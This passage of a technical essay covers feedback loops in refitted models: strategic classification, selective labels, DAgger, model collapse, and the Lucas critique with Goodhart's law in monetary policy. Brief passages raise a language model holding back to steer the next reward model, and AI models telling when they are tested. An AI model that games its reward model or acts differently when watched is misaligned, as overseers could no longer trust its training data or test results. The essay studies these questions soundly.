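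Published bounds for more general problems have a similar form. Wood, Bianchin and Dall'Anese (2021), in *Online Projected Gradient Descent for Stochastic Optimization with Decision-Dependent Distributions*, study gradient steps under a distribution map that changes over time. They show that the distance to the moving stable point is eventually bounded by terms that reflect how far that point drifts. *Stochastic Optimization under Distributional Drift* (2021) also tracks stable models, because the moving optimum is typically hard to follow. *Online Feedback Optimization for Constrained Stochastic Problems with Decision-Dependent Distributions* (2026) bounds the mean-square error when the problem also has constraints.

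Algorithms that average over all past data track drift poorly. If a(t) = 0.1t and s = 0.5, follow-the-leader's forecast after 100 weeks is about 6.7, attendance is about 13.3 and the stable forecast is 20. Ordinary refitting would be wrong by 0.2. Follow-the-leader still has almost no external regret relative to its total loss, because the best single forecast in hindsight loses about as much. A stable sequence can therefore have errors that grow every week.

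Part of the population may change for reasons unrelated to the model while the rest responds to it. Lee and Zrnic (2026), in *Partially Performative Prediction*, describe the data in round t as a mixture of D(θₜ), with weight 1 − αₜ, and an outside distribution Pₜ, with weight αₜ. They ask whether the learner is always better off when αₜ is small.

In the market, whether visitors who ignore the forecast make it better or worse depends on the slope s. Suppose a share α of visitors arrive on coach tours and never see the forecast, and this part of the crowd drifts upward by 0.1 a week. At s = 1.2, forecasts diverge without the tours but settle once α is above one-sixth, with an error of 0.125 at α = 0.5. At s = 0.5, the forecast is exact without the tours but off by 0.067 at α = 0.5.

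Improvement may also change the slope instead of the level. In the earlier example of a policy with a trick, an improvement equivalent to lowering the temperature τ from 1 to 0.25 leaves the stable weight unchanged but makes the weights start alternating. The tracking bounds don't apply here, because they hold only if the response stays weak enough throughout.

### Who moves first

Responders may also anticipate the next model. *Who Leads and Who Follows in Strategic Classification?* (Zrnic, Mazumdar and colleagues, 2021) cites Marieke Möhlmann and Lior Zalmanson's study of ride-share drivers who sometimes log off together. The app registers a shortage of drivers and raises fares, and the drivers log back on.

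Zrnic and colleagues argue that the order of play depends on how often each side updates. Suppose spammers rewrite their messages once a week, while the operator of a spam filter changes it only every few months. The spammers have time to find their best response, so the operator should choose a filter with that response in mind. The operator is then the leader in a Stackelberg game, and the best it can achieve is the performative optimum.

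If the operator retrains every couple of hours and spammers change their messages weekly, each week's messages mostly face a filter already fitted to them. Spammers who understand this choose their messages by anticipating the filter that retraining will produce, so they become the leaders. The slower side leads because the faster side finishes reacting before the slower side moves again.

The paper proves a version of each claim. A slow decision-maker that tries small random changes approaches its own optimum if its risk after people respond is convex. Its total excess loss over T updates grows like √d·T^(3/4), so the average per update falls to zero. A fast decision-maker that refits fully between the agents' moves ends up, on average, at the outcome the agents would choose as leaders, provided they learn from the refits they cause. Refitting quickly to keep up with a changing population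 therefore gives the first move to anyone who can anticipate the refit.

The learner can also benefit when the population leads. Zrnic and colleagues show this for a linear regression. In a simple case, a feature x has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, and the outcome equals the original value of x. Everyone wants a high prediction θx and can raise x by up to 2. If everyone raises it by μ, the best-fitting weight is 1/(1 + μ²), and the average prediction is μ/(1 + μ²).

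| Who leads | Increase in x | Weight | Average prediction | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The learner | 2 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| The people | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 |

When people follow, they raise x as far as they can, because the weight is already fixed. If they lead instead, they stop at 1, because the loss from a lower weight would outweigh the gain from raising x further, and both they and the learner do better. However, the model has no intercept, and adding one would let the learner subtract the common increase and predict perfectly.

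This objection applies less to the result for logistic regression, because only people with the unfavourable label change their features in that setting. Zrnic and colleagues prove that neither side does worse there when the people lead. In simulations, both sides did strictly better with the people leading when people could move by 2 and no more than half of them had the favourable label. When people could move by only 1, who led made no difference in the long run.

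### Holding back to keep a lenient rule

A responder with foresight may accept a loss now to influence the next refit. Suppose a lender accepts applicants who have a letter from an employer. Each round, 100 people who would repay apply with genuine letters. A broker has 150 clients who would default and can forge a letter for any of them. After the first round, the lender learns who would have repaid and continues to accept letters only if most of the applicants with letters would have repaid.

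| Broker's plan | Forged letters accepted, round 1 | Rule after the refit | Forged letters accepted, round 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forge for everyone | 150 | reject letters | 0 | 150 |
| Hold back | 90 | accept letters | 150 | 240 |

The broker's best response to the current rule is to forge all 150 letters. A broker that looks one round ahead forges only 90 in the first round, which keeps the lenient rule in place and gets it 90 more loans in total. Forging fewer letters is better for the broker as long as a loan in the second round is worth more than 40% of one in the first. The lender also does slightly better, making 240 wrong decisions instead of 250, though it would have made only 200 by rejecting letters in both rounds.

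Over many rounds, a broker without foresight would alternate between 150 loans in one round and none in the next, an average of 75 per round. A broker that always forges 90 letters gets 90 loans every round, and the lender's refits never change the rule. The lender would conclude that its rule is stable, and its data would contain no sign of the other 60 clients.

This strategy works only for a responder large enough to affect the refit. If the 150 clients acted separately, each would forge a letter, because one letter makes no difference to the next rule. The ride-share drivers had to coordinate for the same reason. A language model trained against a learned score meets this condition without coordination, because it is the only source of new data. But it may have no motive to hold back, since ordinary training rewards it for the current score, not for steering the next reward model.

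Foresight also undermines the distribution map, which assumes that the data depend only on the deployed model. The same lenient rule leads to 90 forged letters if the broker expects a refit and 150 if it does not, so the data also depend on the lender's refitting procedure. A sensitivity measured under one refitting schedule may therefore not hold under another, and a remedy such as smaller steps may change the response. Economists face a similar problem when firms and households anticipate policy.

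The lender could try to uncover the other 60 clients by announcing that the rule will stay fixed for the next round, but this would work only if the broker believed the announcement. A developer testing an AI system this way would have a further difficulty, because there is some evidence that AI models can tell when they are being trained or tested.

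## Accurate labels and an adequate model class

All the results so far, including those for responders with memory, treat the recorded outcomes as the true ones. The proofs assume that each record z = (x, y) is drawn from D(θ) and that the loss on the recorded y is the loss that matters. If a clerk enters the outcomes wrongly, the convergence theorem still holds, but the refitted models converge to one that predicts the clerk's entries well, not necessarily the true outcomes.

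This problem can't arise in Perdomo and colleagues' lending simulation, because gaming never changes who defaults and the lender learns every outcome immediately. A real lender sees the new features right away, but Kehrenberg and colleagues note that it may wait years to see who defaults. They add that a lender that could find the labels reliably and automatically would not need a model.

### When one refit is enough

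Suppose people change their inputs x in response to the model, but the relation between inputs and outcomes stays the same. Let m(x) be the average outcome for people with input x. Suppose also that the model class is well-specified, so some model θ* predicts m(x) exactly for every x. Under squared loss, a candidate θ has the following expected loss on the data induced by a deployed model φ:

$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D(\varphi)}\big[\mathrm{Var}(y\mid x)\big]+\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D(\varphi)}\big[(f_\theta(x)-m(x))^2\big]$$

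Here f_θ(x) is the candidate's prediction. The first term does not depend on θ. The second is never negative and equals zero at θ*, so θ* is a best fit whatever φ was. If every other model in the class makes an error on some of the inputs the data cover, θ* is the only best fit. One refit then gives θ* from any starting point, and later refits leave it unchanged.

The argument holds however far the inputs move. Suppose the outcome is 2x plus noise, the model predicts θx, and everyone moves to x = 1 + 10θ. The data then move by about 22 units for each unit of θ. At θ = 0, people are at 1, the average outcome is 2, and the fitted θ is 2. After the lender deploys that model, people move to 21, the average outcome is 42, and the fitted θ is again 2. The applicants described earlier, who became able to repay by paying off debts, are an example.

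Hardt and Mendler-Dünner point out that the convergence theorem doesn't require a well-specified model class, but it does require the population's response to be weak. The one-step result, by contrast, allows any response, as long as the model class is adequate, the labels are accurate, the data cover the relevant inputs and the relation between inputs and outcomes doesn't change.

A class that is too simple can bring back all the trouble of a strong response. Suppose the outcome is exactly x², the model still predicts θx, and everyone moves to x = 1 + sθ. The best fit to people who are all at x is θ = x, so refitting gives

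$$\theta_{t+1}=1+s\,\theta_t$$

which is the rule for the market forecast. At s = −1.2 the models swing ever wider, even though every label is correct and each refit matches its data perfectly. A model of the form θx² would have been right after one refit. A central bank that fits too simple a relation between inflation and unemployment can get into a similar loop, as the next section describes.

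Gaps in the data can preserve a model's mistake indefinitely. Suppose 90% of applicants from a new district would repay, but a lender's first model estimates 60%, and the lender requires 80%. The lender makes no loans in the district, so it collects no repayment data there that could correct the estimate when the model is refitted.

The relation between inputs and outcomes changes when applicants game a score, as they did with the earlier cutoff of 50, or when a prediction affects the outcome directly, as the market forecast does. In both cases, convergence still requires the population to respond only weakly to the model, even if the labels are accurate and the model class is flexible.

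### A constant error in the labels

Label errors are harder to detect, because they also affect the data used to check the model. Suppose the gate counter at the market mistakes 200 stallholders for visitors every week. Attendance is in thousands, so each recorded figure is too high by b = 0.2, and refitting gives

$$\theta_{t+1}=1+s\,\theta_t+b$$

Setting both forecasts equal gives a fixed point of

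$$\theta=\frac{1}{1-s}+\frac{b}{1-s}$$

The error moves the fixed point by b/(1 − s). At s = 0.5, the forecast settles at 2.4 instead of 2. Actual attendance is then 1 + 0.5 × 2.4 = 2.2, but the counter records 2.4, so the forecast appears exactly right. The recorded figures vary around the forecast as much as they would with an accurate counter, so the loss on the refitted data is the same.

The inflated forecast attracts 200 more people, so half of the extra 0.4 comes true. With a stronger response, a larger share does. At s = 0.9, the same counting error raises the forecast by 2 and attendance by 1.8. An auditor who counted the crowd properly would find the forecast off by 0.2 in both cases. That gap equals the counting error, but at s = 0.9 it is much smaller than the error's effect on attendance.

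A similar bound holds for any loop with a contraction ratio ρ below 1. Suppose label errors move each refit by at most b from where accurate labels would put it. If the refits settle at a distance d from the true stable model, then one more refit gives d ≤ ρd + b, so d ≤ b/(1 − ρ). A constant error in the market's labels doesn't slow convergence, but it makes the loop settle on the wrong model.

Premise 1 of the reply to Goodhart's law is that each refit makes the proxy accurate where the optimizer now is. If the labels are flawed, the refit instead makes the proxy agree with the labels there, including their errors.

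### Errors that grow with the responder's effort

The responder may also alter the labels. Suppose the stallholders supply the attendance figures and want to keep the sponsors that a higher forecast attracts. They therefore inflate the figures by kθ, and the refit becomes 1 + (s + k)θ.

At s = 0.5 and k = 0.3, the forecast settles at 5 thousand people above last year's average, but actual attendance is only 3.5 thousand above it. The other 1.5 thousand are false entries in the records. At k = 0.6, the combined slope is 1.1 and the forecast grows without bound, although refitting would converge if the records were accurate. The sensitivity ε in the theorem is therefore that of the recorded data, including any manipulation of the records.

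False reporting can also stabilize a loop. At s = −1.2, the forecasts diverge when the reported figures are accurate, but they converge when false reporting with k = 0.3 brings the combined slope to −0.9. Convergence is therefore not evidence that the labels are accurate.

A responder that gains from a high recorded figure will tend to raise it in whatever way is easiest, whether that improves the outcome or only the record. If greater capability makes the record easier to influence, k rises. Human raters who judge a language model's answers can make errors of this kind (see the section on reward models).

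### An expert who labels every state

In some problems, the learner can get correct labels for any situation its own behaviour leads to. Imitation learning trains a policy to copy an expert, such as a driver, from examples. If the policy errs with probability e at each step in situations the expert meets, it can average as many as T²e mistakes over T steps, because one mistake may lead to situations the expert never met. With e = 0.001 and T = 100, that is 10 mistakes, compared with 0.1 if the policy only met situations the expert meets.

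Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, correct this with an algorithm called DAgger, short for dataset aggregation. In its simplest form, it has four steps:

1. Fit a policy to the expert's demonstrations.
2. Run the policy and record the situations it gets into.
3. Ask the expert for the right action in each of them.
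4. Add these labels to all the earlier data, refit, and return to step 2.

This method is follow-the-leader with an expert supplying the labels. The policy changes which situations arise but not the expert's action in a given situation, so only the inputs shift. If the policy class contained the expert's exact rule and the data covered enough situations, one refit would be enough.

Ross and colleagues assume less, only that the loss is strongly convex and that, for any mix of situations, some available policy has a low loss. After a number of rounds roughly proportional to T, at least one of the policies has a similarly low loss on the situations it gets into, and the number of mistakes grows in proportion to T instead of T². If the true goal is something other than copying the expert, the guarantee also depends on whether the expert could recover from the policy's mistakes. When a single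 mistake is irreversible, the bound may be no better than for ordinary imitation.

They tested DAgger on a racing game where the kart can fall off a floating track. A policy trained only on a human's laps did not improve with more laps, because the laps were similar and contained few examples of recovering from a mistake. With DAgger and one lap of new data per round, after 15 rounds the policy never fell off. An earlier method that mixes several policies at random still fell about twice per lap after 20 rounds. In a Super Mario game, policies trained by ordinary imitation often got stuck against obstacles, because the expert always jumped well before reaching them. DAgger's training data included those situations, and its policies learned to get out of them.

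These are good examples of correction working, but the labels were unusually reliable. The Mario expert was a planning program that could read the game's internal state and simulate the results of each action exactly. Nothing in either game gained from misleading the expert.

### Outcomes that nobody observes

No expert can tell a lender whether a rejected applicant would have repaid. Researchers call labels selective when an earlier decision determines whose outcomes appear in the data. *From Biased Selective Labels to Pseudo-Labels* (2024) lists examples from medical diagnosis, child welfare, hiring, policing and credit. Medicine has a closely related problem called verification bias, in which estimates of a test's accuracy can be wrong if only some patients go on to have the definitive test. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026) traces this problem to a 1983 paper by Begg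 and Greenes.

Suppose half of a lender's low-scoring applicants have steady jobs. Of these, 90% would repay, compared with 30% of the others. The loan officer can tell who has a steady job and lends only to them, but the records don't include jobs. A model fitted to the resulting loans gives every low-scoring applicant a 90% chance of repaying. It predicts repayment by people whom an officer already expected to repay, which *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) describes as answering a different question from the one intended.

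If the lender now replaces the officer with the model, it lends to all low-scoring applicants, and 60% repay. The next refit corrects the estimate. If the lender requires an estimated repayment rate of 80%, it then stops lending to this group and gets no more outcomes from it. Refitting can correct an estimate that is too high, because the lender sees the loans that fail, but not one that is too low, as in the new district, because the lender never makes the loans that would have succeeded.

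From the officer's records alone, the repayment rate for all low-scoring applicants could be anything from 45% to 95%, because only half of them got loans and 90% of those repaid. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) likewise obtains only a range of possible answers when the decision-maker knows things that the records omit. To get a single answer, it assumes that approval is unrelated to the outcome among people with the same recorded features, and that each kind of person has some chance of approval. Both assumptions fail for a lender whose officer judges by jobs and whose later model rejects the whole group.

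The 2018 paper proposes learning from the experts' judgement in cases where they consistently refuse, to make up for the missing outcomes. This helps if the experts are right, but it copies their mistake if they are all wrong in the same way. *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) instead uses disagreement between decision-makers, since an applicant whom one officer refuses might have got a loan from another. A lender could also approve a small random share of the applicants it would normally reject. It would then learn that 60% of the low-scoring group repay, but it would also make some bad loans.

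### Labels made by the model

Sometimes a model's outputs become labels in its later training data. Taori and Hashimoto (2022), in *Data Feedback Loops*, consider an image-tagging program whose users post photos online, some with tags they wrote and some with the program's tags. The developer later collects these photos and retrains the program. Each round adds m examples labeled by humans and k labeled by the latest model to the training data.

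Their result concerns a chosen statistic, such as the share of images tagged as female. Suppose that training never moves this share, on average, by more than δ from its value in the training data. Then however many rounds pass, the model's predictions differ from the original human labels by at most

$$\frac{m+k}{m}\,\delta$$

If the model supplies a share s = k/(m + k) of the new labels, the limit is δ/(1 − s), the same amplification as in the market. The limit is 2δ when the model supplies half of the new labels and 5δ when it supplies 80%.

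The size of δ depends on how the model assigns labels. Suppose two-thirds of the women in a set of hospital photos are nurses, one-third are doctors, and the photos don't show which is which. A model that minimizes errors labels them all as nurses, which adds 33 percentage points to the share of nurses. One that labels a random two-thirds as nurses makes more errors but leaves the share unchanged. If 80% of new labels came from the model that labels every woman a nurse, the share of nurses in the training data would approach 93%.

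Taori and Hashimoto found both small and large effects:

- In a set of small images, half of them of dogs, the share of predictions that were dogs rose by only 0.8 percentage points when 80% of new labels came from the model. Accuracy improved by 1.6 points over the same 90 rounds because the dataset grew.
- In photos of activities where about 70% of the people were labelled female, the first model predicted female 90% of the time. After 16 rounds with 80% model-made labels, the figure was 97%.
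- When GPT-2, an early language model, completed sentences by always searching for the most probable text, the average number of quotation marks rose from 2.5 to 5.7 in 13 rounds. When it sampled its words at random from the likelier ones, the number rose only from 0.4 to 0.6.

The image results show why a developer shouldn't rely on overall accuracy to detect this problem. In the last case, the rise was larger than the theoretical limit. Taori and Hashimoto had estimated δ from the first model alone, which can understate it, and they had no guarantee that the search method would keep δ small. Deliberately overfitting the model mostly stopped the rise, since overfitted models tend to reproduce the variety in their training data, but it made the model far worse at predicting new text.

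### Models trained on generated data

A generative model can produce whole records as well as labels. Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024), in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, define model collapse as a process in which generated data pollute the training set of the next generation of models. Rare content disappears first, and later models may produce output that varies little and barely resembles the original data.

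Chance alone can cause this. Suppose a phrase makes up 0.1% of a model's output and the next model trains on 1,000 phrases from that output. The probability that the sample doesn't include the phrase is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%. If the phrase is missing and the next model learns the sample's frequencies exactly, it will never produce the phrase, so no later model trained only on its output can recover it. Shumailov and colleagues prove that a normal distribution repeatedly refitted to fixed-size samples of its own output eventually loses all its variance, while its expected distance from the original data grows without limit.

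The role of real data is easiest to see for an average μ. If a share α of each training set is real, and sampling adds an independent error with variance v each time, the estimates follow

$$\theta_{t+1}=\alpha\mu+(1-\alpha)\theta_t+\text{error}$$

This is again the market's rule, with slope 1 − α. If α is zero, the errors accumulate as a random walk, which is how *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) treats recursive training. If α is positive, the variance of the estimate settles at v/(1 − (1 − α)²), which is 1.3v when half of the data are real, 5.3v when 10% are, and about 50v when 1% are.

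Shumailov and colleagues saw a similar pattern when they fine-tuned successive versions of a 125-million-parameter language model, each on text generated by the previous one. Without any of the original text, perplexity worsened from 20 to 28. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely next words that would be as hard to predict. When they kept a random 10% of the original text, the model degraded only slightly.

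Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) object in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* that developers usually keep old data. They compared replacing the data in each generation with adding generated data to everything collected earlier. For linear models, replacement makes the error grow in proportion to the number of generations n. With accumulation, generation i adds only 1/i² times the first generation's error, so the total never exceeds about 1.64 times that error. The larger dataset doesn't fully explain this difference, because the error still grows without limit, roughly like log n, if the dataset grows at the same rate but contains only generated data.

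Their experiments mostly support this. Small language models trained on children's stories and a model that generates the shapes of molecules got worse under replacement but not under accumulation. For a model that generates faces, accumulation only slowed the decline, and details such as glasses disappeared. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had written the "real" stories, so the fixed reference dataset that protected the later models did not have to be written by people.

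Later theoretical papers differ on how much real data is enough. *Model Collapse Is Avoidable Even as Real Data Vanishes* (2026) proves that estimates of a normal distribution still converge to the truth with any fixed share of real data above zero, and even if the share falls slowly to zero. It also finds that the estimated mean converges more slowly when the share is smaller. *Preventing Model Collapse* (2026) uses a geometric analysis to conclude that developers need more human data than earlier work implied. *Can Generative Artificial Intelligence Survive Data Contamination?* (2026) cautions that existing proofs of convergence rely on a growing real dataset and on models with a fixed form. For diffusion models, which generate images by gradually removing noise, *Quantifying Error Propagation and Model Collapse in Diffusion Models* (2026) derives a minimum error for a single generation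 and tracks it through later ones.

Part of the disagreement is about what counts as collapse. Gerstgrasser and colleagues mean an error that keeps growing. *Context Collapse* (2026) describes a stricter result by Elvis Dohmatob and colleagues, in which as little as 0.1% generated data can stop a model from improving as its dataset grows. A bounded error can still stay above some level however much data is added. For example, if 0.1% of the records are each too high by 10, the average is too high by 0.01 regardless of the number of records. *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025) cites a finding that accumulation leaves the final model worse than one trained on real data alone.

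Taori and Hashimoto, Shumailov and colleagues, and Gerstgrasser and colleagues all draw their real data from a fixed distribution. If people change their behaviour in response to the model, fresh human data change too. Adding more of these data makes the model depend less on its own output, but does not by itself make the refits converge.

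## The Lucas critique and Goodhart's law in monetary policy

Decades before machine learning researchers studied the problem, governments were refitting models to economies that responded to those models. In the 1960s and 1970s, two fitted relations guided much of their policy. One linked the amount of money in an economy to national income. The other, the Phillips curve, linked higher inflation to lower unemployment. Charles Goodhart's law came from the relation between money and income, and Robert Lucas's critique is best known for its treatment of the Phillips curve.

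### Goodhart on monetary targets

*Problems of Monetary Management* (Goodhart, 1984), a reprint of the paper Goodhart gave in Sydney in 1975, starts with the system of monetary control that Britain adopted in 1971. He calls the experience of running it "troublesome and at times unhappy". His later reference entry, *Goodhart's law* (2018), describes the wider pattern behind the law, in which central banks that adopted monetary targets tended to pick the measure of money that had so far had the steadiest relation to national income. By 1975 many of these relations had broken down, and in most countries the relation for the chosen measure had broken down worst.

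Suppose a central bank finds that bank deposits have always equalled half of annual national income. It wants income to grow by 5%, so it limits deposit growth to 5%. Banks respond by offering accounts that fall outside the official definition of a deposit, and people spend from those accounts too. If income grows by 12% while official deposits grow by 5%, the ratio of deposits to income falls from 0.50 to about 0.47. The central bank can refit the ratio, but the ratio will keep falling as long as the limit gives people a reason to move their money.

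Goodhart admits that the oil shock, high inflation and a property boom would have disturbed these relations anyway. Regressional Goodhart probably contributed as well, since the measure with the best past fit owed some of that fit to luck. But losing that luck would only lower its fit to the level of the other measures, not below it. Goodhart describes his law as a throwaway line based on limited observation, unlike Lucas's critique, which had a theory behind it.

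### Lucas on coefficients that depend on policy

In *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976), Robert Lucas examined the large statistical models that governments used to compare policies. Modellers estimated how households and firms behave, held those estimates fixed and calculated what would happen under each policy. Lucas objected that people's behaviour depends on the policy they expect, so changing the policy also changes the behaviour that the modellers had estimated.

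His Phillips-curve example concerns sellers who see the price of their own product rise. They can't tell at first whether demand has shifted towards it, which is a reason to produce more, or whether all prices are rising, which is not. They treat part of the rise as a shift in demand, so output rises above its trend when inflation π exceeds expected inflation πᵉ:

$$\text{output gap}=b\,\frac{v_r}{v_r+v_g}\,(\pi-\pi^e)$$

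Here b measures how readily sellers respond to a better relative price, v_r is the variance of relative prices, and v_g is the variance of unexpected changes in the general price level. With b = 1, v_r = 3 and v_g = 1, each point of unexpected inflation raises output by 0.75%.

If inflation has averaged 2% and people expect 2%, a regression on these data gives an output gap of 0.75π − 1.5, where π is inflation and both are in percent. The equation predicts that inflation of 6% would keep output 3% above trend. But if the government makes 6% its policy, people come to expect it and output returns to trend. Refitting the equation now gives 0.75π − 4.5, which fits the new data just as well and predicts that 10% inflation would raise output to 3% above trend. Each refit corrects the intercept for the current policy, but the next policy change makes it wrong again.

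An equation that also includes last year's inflation has the same fault. Suppose 80% of any deviation of inflation from its average carries over to the next year, and people use this to forecast. The fitted equation then has a coefficient of 0.75 on this year's inflation and −0.6 on last year's. Their sum implies that a permanent one-point rise in inflation raises output by 0.15%, when the actual effect is zero. More erratic policy also lowers the slope. If v_g rises from 1 to 9, the slope falls from 0.75 to 0.25, because sellers learn that a higher price usually reflects general inflation.

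Lucas accepted that refitting improves forecasts. Forecasters at the time often re-estimated their equations, or shifted an intercept after a run of errors in one direction, and he thought it would be foolish to keep using equations that fitted worse. He compared their practice to a model by Thomas Cooley and Edward Prescott in which the coefficients follow a random walk. Such a model may forecast the next quarter well, but the variance of the drift over 40 quarters is 40 times the variance over one quarter, and it grows without limit as the horizon lengthens. A good record at short-term forecasting is therefore no evidence that a model can be used to compare long-term policies.

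The errors can be large. Lucas considered an investment tax credit that is absent for five years on average and then available for one. Firms that know this pattern invest while the credit is available. By his figures, introducing this credit raises the amount of capital they want by about 4.5 times as much as a permanent credit would, though he expected a smaller ratio if firms adjusted more slowly.

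Lucas's remedy was to estimate how behaviour depends on the policy rule. This requires structural parameters, which are parameters that policy does not change. In the example, b depends on how easily sellers can store goods and on whether people would rather work now or later, and Lucas saw no reason for v_r to vary with policy either. A modeller who knows b and v_r can calculate, before anyone tries a policy with v_g = 9, that the slope will fall to 0.25 under it. In the terms used for refitted models, the modeller derives the distribution map instead of observing it at one point. Research that derives such responses from individual choices grew out of this critique, and Jagadeesan and colleagues draw the parallel with strategic classification.

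The remedy works only for policies that people understand. If the government changes policy without any announced pattern, people learn the new one gradually, and Lucas thought no model could predict how they would respond in the meantime.

### A government that cannot keep its promise

Lucas's example leaves open where a government ends up if it keeps acting on its estimates. The answer builds on a simpler model from work by Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott in 1977 and Robert Barro and David Gordon in 1983. Cho, Williams and Sargent (2002), in *Escaping Nash Inflation*, use a version in which unemployment is

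$$u=u^*-\kappa(\pi-\pi^e)$$

and the government wants to minimize u² + π². Only unexpected inflation lowers unemployment. Let u* = 5 and κ = 1, and ignore random shocks for now.

If the government promises zero inflation and people believe it, keeping the promise gives unemployment of 5 and a loss of 25. But once people expect zero, the government does better by breaking the promise. Inflation of 2.5 would bring unemployment down to 2.5, for a loss of 12.5. People foresee this and don't believe the promise. If people expect inflation of πᵉ, the government's best choice is π = (5 + πᵉ)/2, so the only expectation that comes true is 5. Unemployment is then still 5, and the loss is 50.

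Economists call this problem time inconsistency, because the policy that is best to announce is no longer best when the time comes to carry it out. A government that can commit to its announced policy has the loss of 25. Deciding afresh each period, which economists call discretion, raises the loss to 50, even though the government understands the economy perfectly.

### Refitting the Phillips curve

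Thomas Sargent's 1999 book *The Conquest of American Inflation* models a government that doesn't know that expectations matter. The government fits a line relating unemployment to inflation, chooses the inflation rate that looks best on that line, and refits the line when new data arrive. Actual inflation equals the chosen rate plus a random error, and the public foresees the chosen rate but not the error.

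Suppose the government has been planning inflation of m. The errors in its control trace out the short-run trade-off, so the regression has a slope of −1. Average unemployment is 5, so the fitted line is u = (5 + m) − π. This is the true relation for people who expect m, but the government takes it to hold for any policy. It therefore plans inflation of (5 + m)/2 next. If it uses only data from its latest policy, with enough data to fit the line exactly, then starting from zero inflation it gets the following results (the losses leave out the small contribution of the random errors):

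| Planned inflation in the data | Fitted line | Next plan | Loss the government expects | Actual loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 − π | 2.5 | 12.5 | 31.3 |
| 2.5 | 7.5 − π | 3.75 | 28.1 | 39.1 |
| 3.75 | 8.75 − π | 4.38 | 38.3 | 44.1 |
| 4.38 | 9.38 − π | 4.69 | 43.9 | 47.0 |
| 5 | 10 − π | 5 | 50 | 50 |

Each refit halves the distance to 5. For other values of κ, each refit multiplies the distance by κ²/(1 + κ²), which is below 1, so refitting converges however strong the trade-off is. The final loss is 1 + κ² times the loss under zero inflation, or ten times as large when κ is 3. This case satisfies premises 1 and 2 of the reply to Goodhart's law (each refit is accurate, and the refits converge) but not premise 3 (the result is good).

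The end point is a self-confirming equilibrium, a state in which beliefs fit all the data that acting on them produces but may be wrong about other actions. At 5% inflation, the government's fitted line predicts the data correctly. It also implies that zero inflation would raise unemployment to 10%, for a loss of 100, but the actual loss would be 25. The government has no reason to try zero inflation, so it never finds this out. Cho and colleagues call this an experimentation trap.

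Adding expected inflation to the regression would not be enough to move the government away from a plan of 5, because expected inflation is constant while the plan stays there, and no regression can separate its effect from the intercept. The government needs data from different plans. Suppose it controls inflation with a standard error of 0.3 and pools equal amounts of data from the first three rows of the table. Average unemployment was 5 in all three, so the pooled slope is only about −0.04, and the government would plan inflation of about 0.2.

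### Escapes from high inflation

Pooling of this kind can happen by accident. If planned inflation varies with variance V and the control error has variance s², the fitted slope is

$$-\kappa\,\frac{s^2}{s^2+V}$$

In Cho and colleagues' model, the government gives each new observation a fixed weight, so old data gradually lose influence and the estimates keep fluctuating. An escape starts when inflation and unemployment happen to rise or fall together for a while, which flattens the estimated slope. If the slope changes from −1 to −0.9, the government lowers planned inflation from 5 to about 4.7. The public foresees the cut, so average unemployment doesn't rise, and the next estimate is flatter still.

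This process reinforces itself. If half of the data come from a plan of 5 and half from a plan of 4, the slope with s = 0.3 is about −0.26, and the government plans inflation of 1.5. That larger cut adds still more variation to the data. An unusual run of small shocks is enough to start the process. Once inflation is close to zero, the plan again varies little. As the data from the fall lose weight, the control errors dominate the regression, the slope returns towards −1, and inflation climbs slowly back to 5.

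QuantEcon's *Adaptive Learning and Escape Dynamics*, an online lecture that replicates a chapter of Sargent's book, simulates this over 1,000 periods, with past inflation and unemployment added to the government's equation. When the government weighs all its data equally, inflation stays near 5. When each new observation gets a weight of 2.5%, inflation averages 1.41 and is below 2 in 77% of periods. Giving older data less weight leads to better policy here because the estimates keep changing enough to generate experiments.

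Cho and colleagues show that the randomness affects when an escape happens much more than where it leads. As the weight on new data becomes small, nearly all escapes follow a single path towards low inflation. The expected wait for an escape grows roughly like exp(S/g), where g is the weight on new data and S measures how unusual the necessary shocks are. Ignoring slower-growing factors, halving g roughly squares the wait, so a wait of 100 periods would become one of about 10,000.

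### How well the story fits the United States

US inflation rose through the 1960s and 1970s and fell sharply after Paul Volcker became chairman of the Federal Reserve in 1979. The simulated escapes look similar, so officials could have learned to cut inflation from their own imperfect regressions. Sargent compares this account with a simpler one, in which officials learned from economists that the long-run trade-off doesn't exist. Both accounts predict a fall in inflation, so the similarity between the simulated and actual paths doesn't show which is right.

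The original model makes lowering inflation too painless. Because the public foresees every planned cut, lowering inflation does not raise unemployment on average, whereas US unemployment rose above 10% in 1982. The model also does not explain why inflation became steadier as well as lower. Ellison and Yates, in *Escaping Nash and Volatile Inflation*, explain this by letting the central bank react to some of the shocks that hit the economy.

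Whether inflation stays low after it falls depends, in these models, on an assumption that is hard to check. In simulations by Christopher Sims and Heetaik Chung, which preceded Sargent's book, inflation falls and stays low, while in Sargent's simulations it climbs back. QuantEcon's *Priors, Escapes, and Learning Cycles* traces the difference to the government's prior, its assumption about how the coefficients of its equation drift. Sargent and Williams (2003), in *Impacts of Priors on Convergence and Escapes from Nash Inflation*, find that under some priors the self-confirming equilibrium is not even locally stable, although it meets the E-stability condition described earlier. Because the model can produce either a lasting or a temporary fall, depending on the prior, it is difficult to refute with one country's inflation record.

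### Whether the critique matters in practice

Lucas showed that coefficients can change with policy, but how much they change is an empirical question. Blanchard, in *The Lucas Critique and the Volcker Deflation*, tested this on the change in US monetary policy in October 1979. He found little evidence that the policy change directly affected the Phillips curve, at least until 1982, but it substantially affected the relation between short-term and long-term interest rates.

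In *The Phillips Curve and the Lucas Critique*, Alogoskoufis and Smith used much longer records, covering Britain from 1857 to 1987 and the United States from 1892 to 1987, and reached a different conclusion. Their wage equations shifted substantially when the behaviour of inflation changed. The two main shifts coincided with the end of the classical gold standard in 1914 and the collapse of the Bretton Woods system of fixed exchange rates in the late 1960s.

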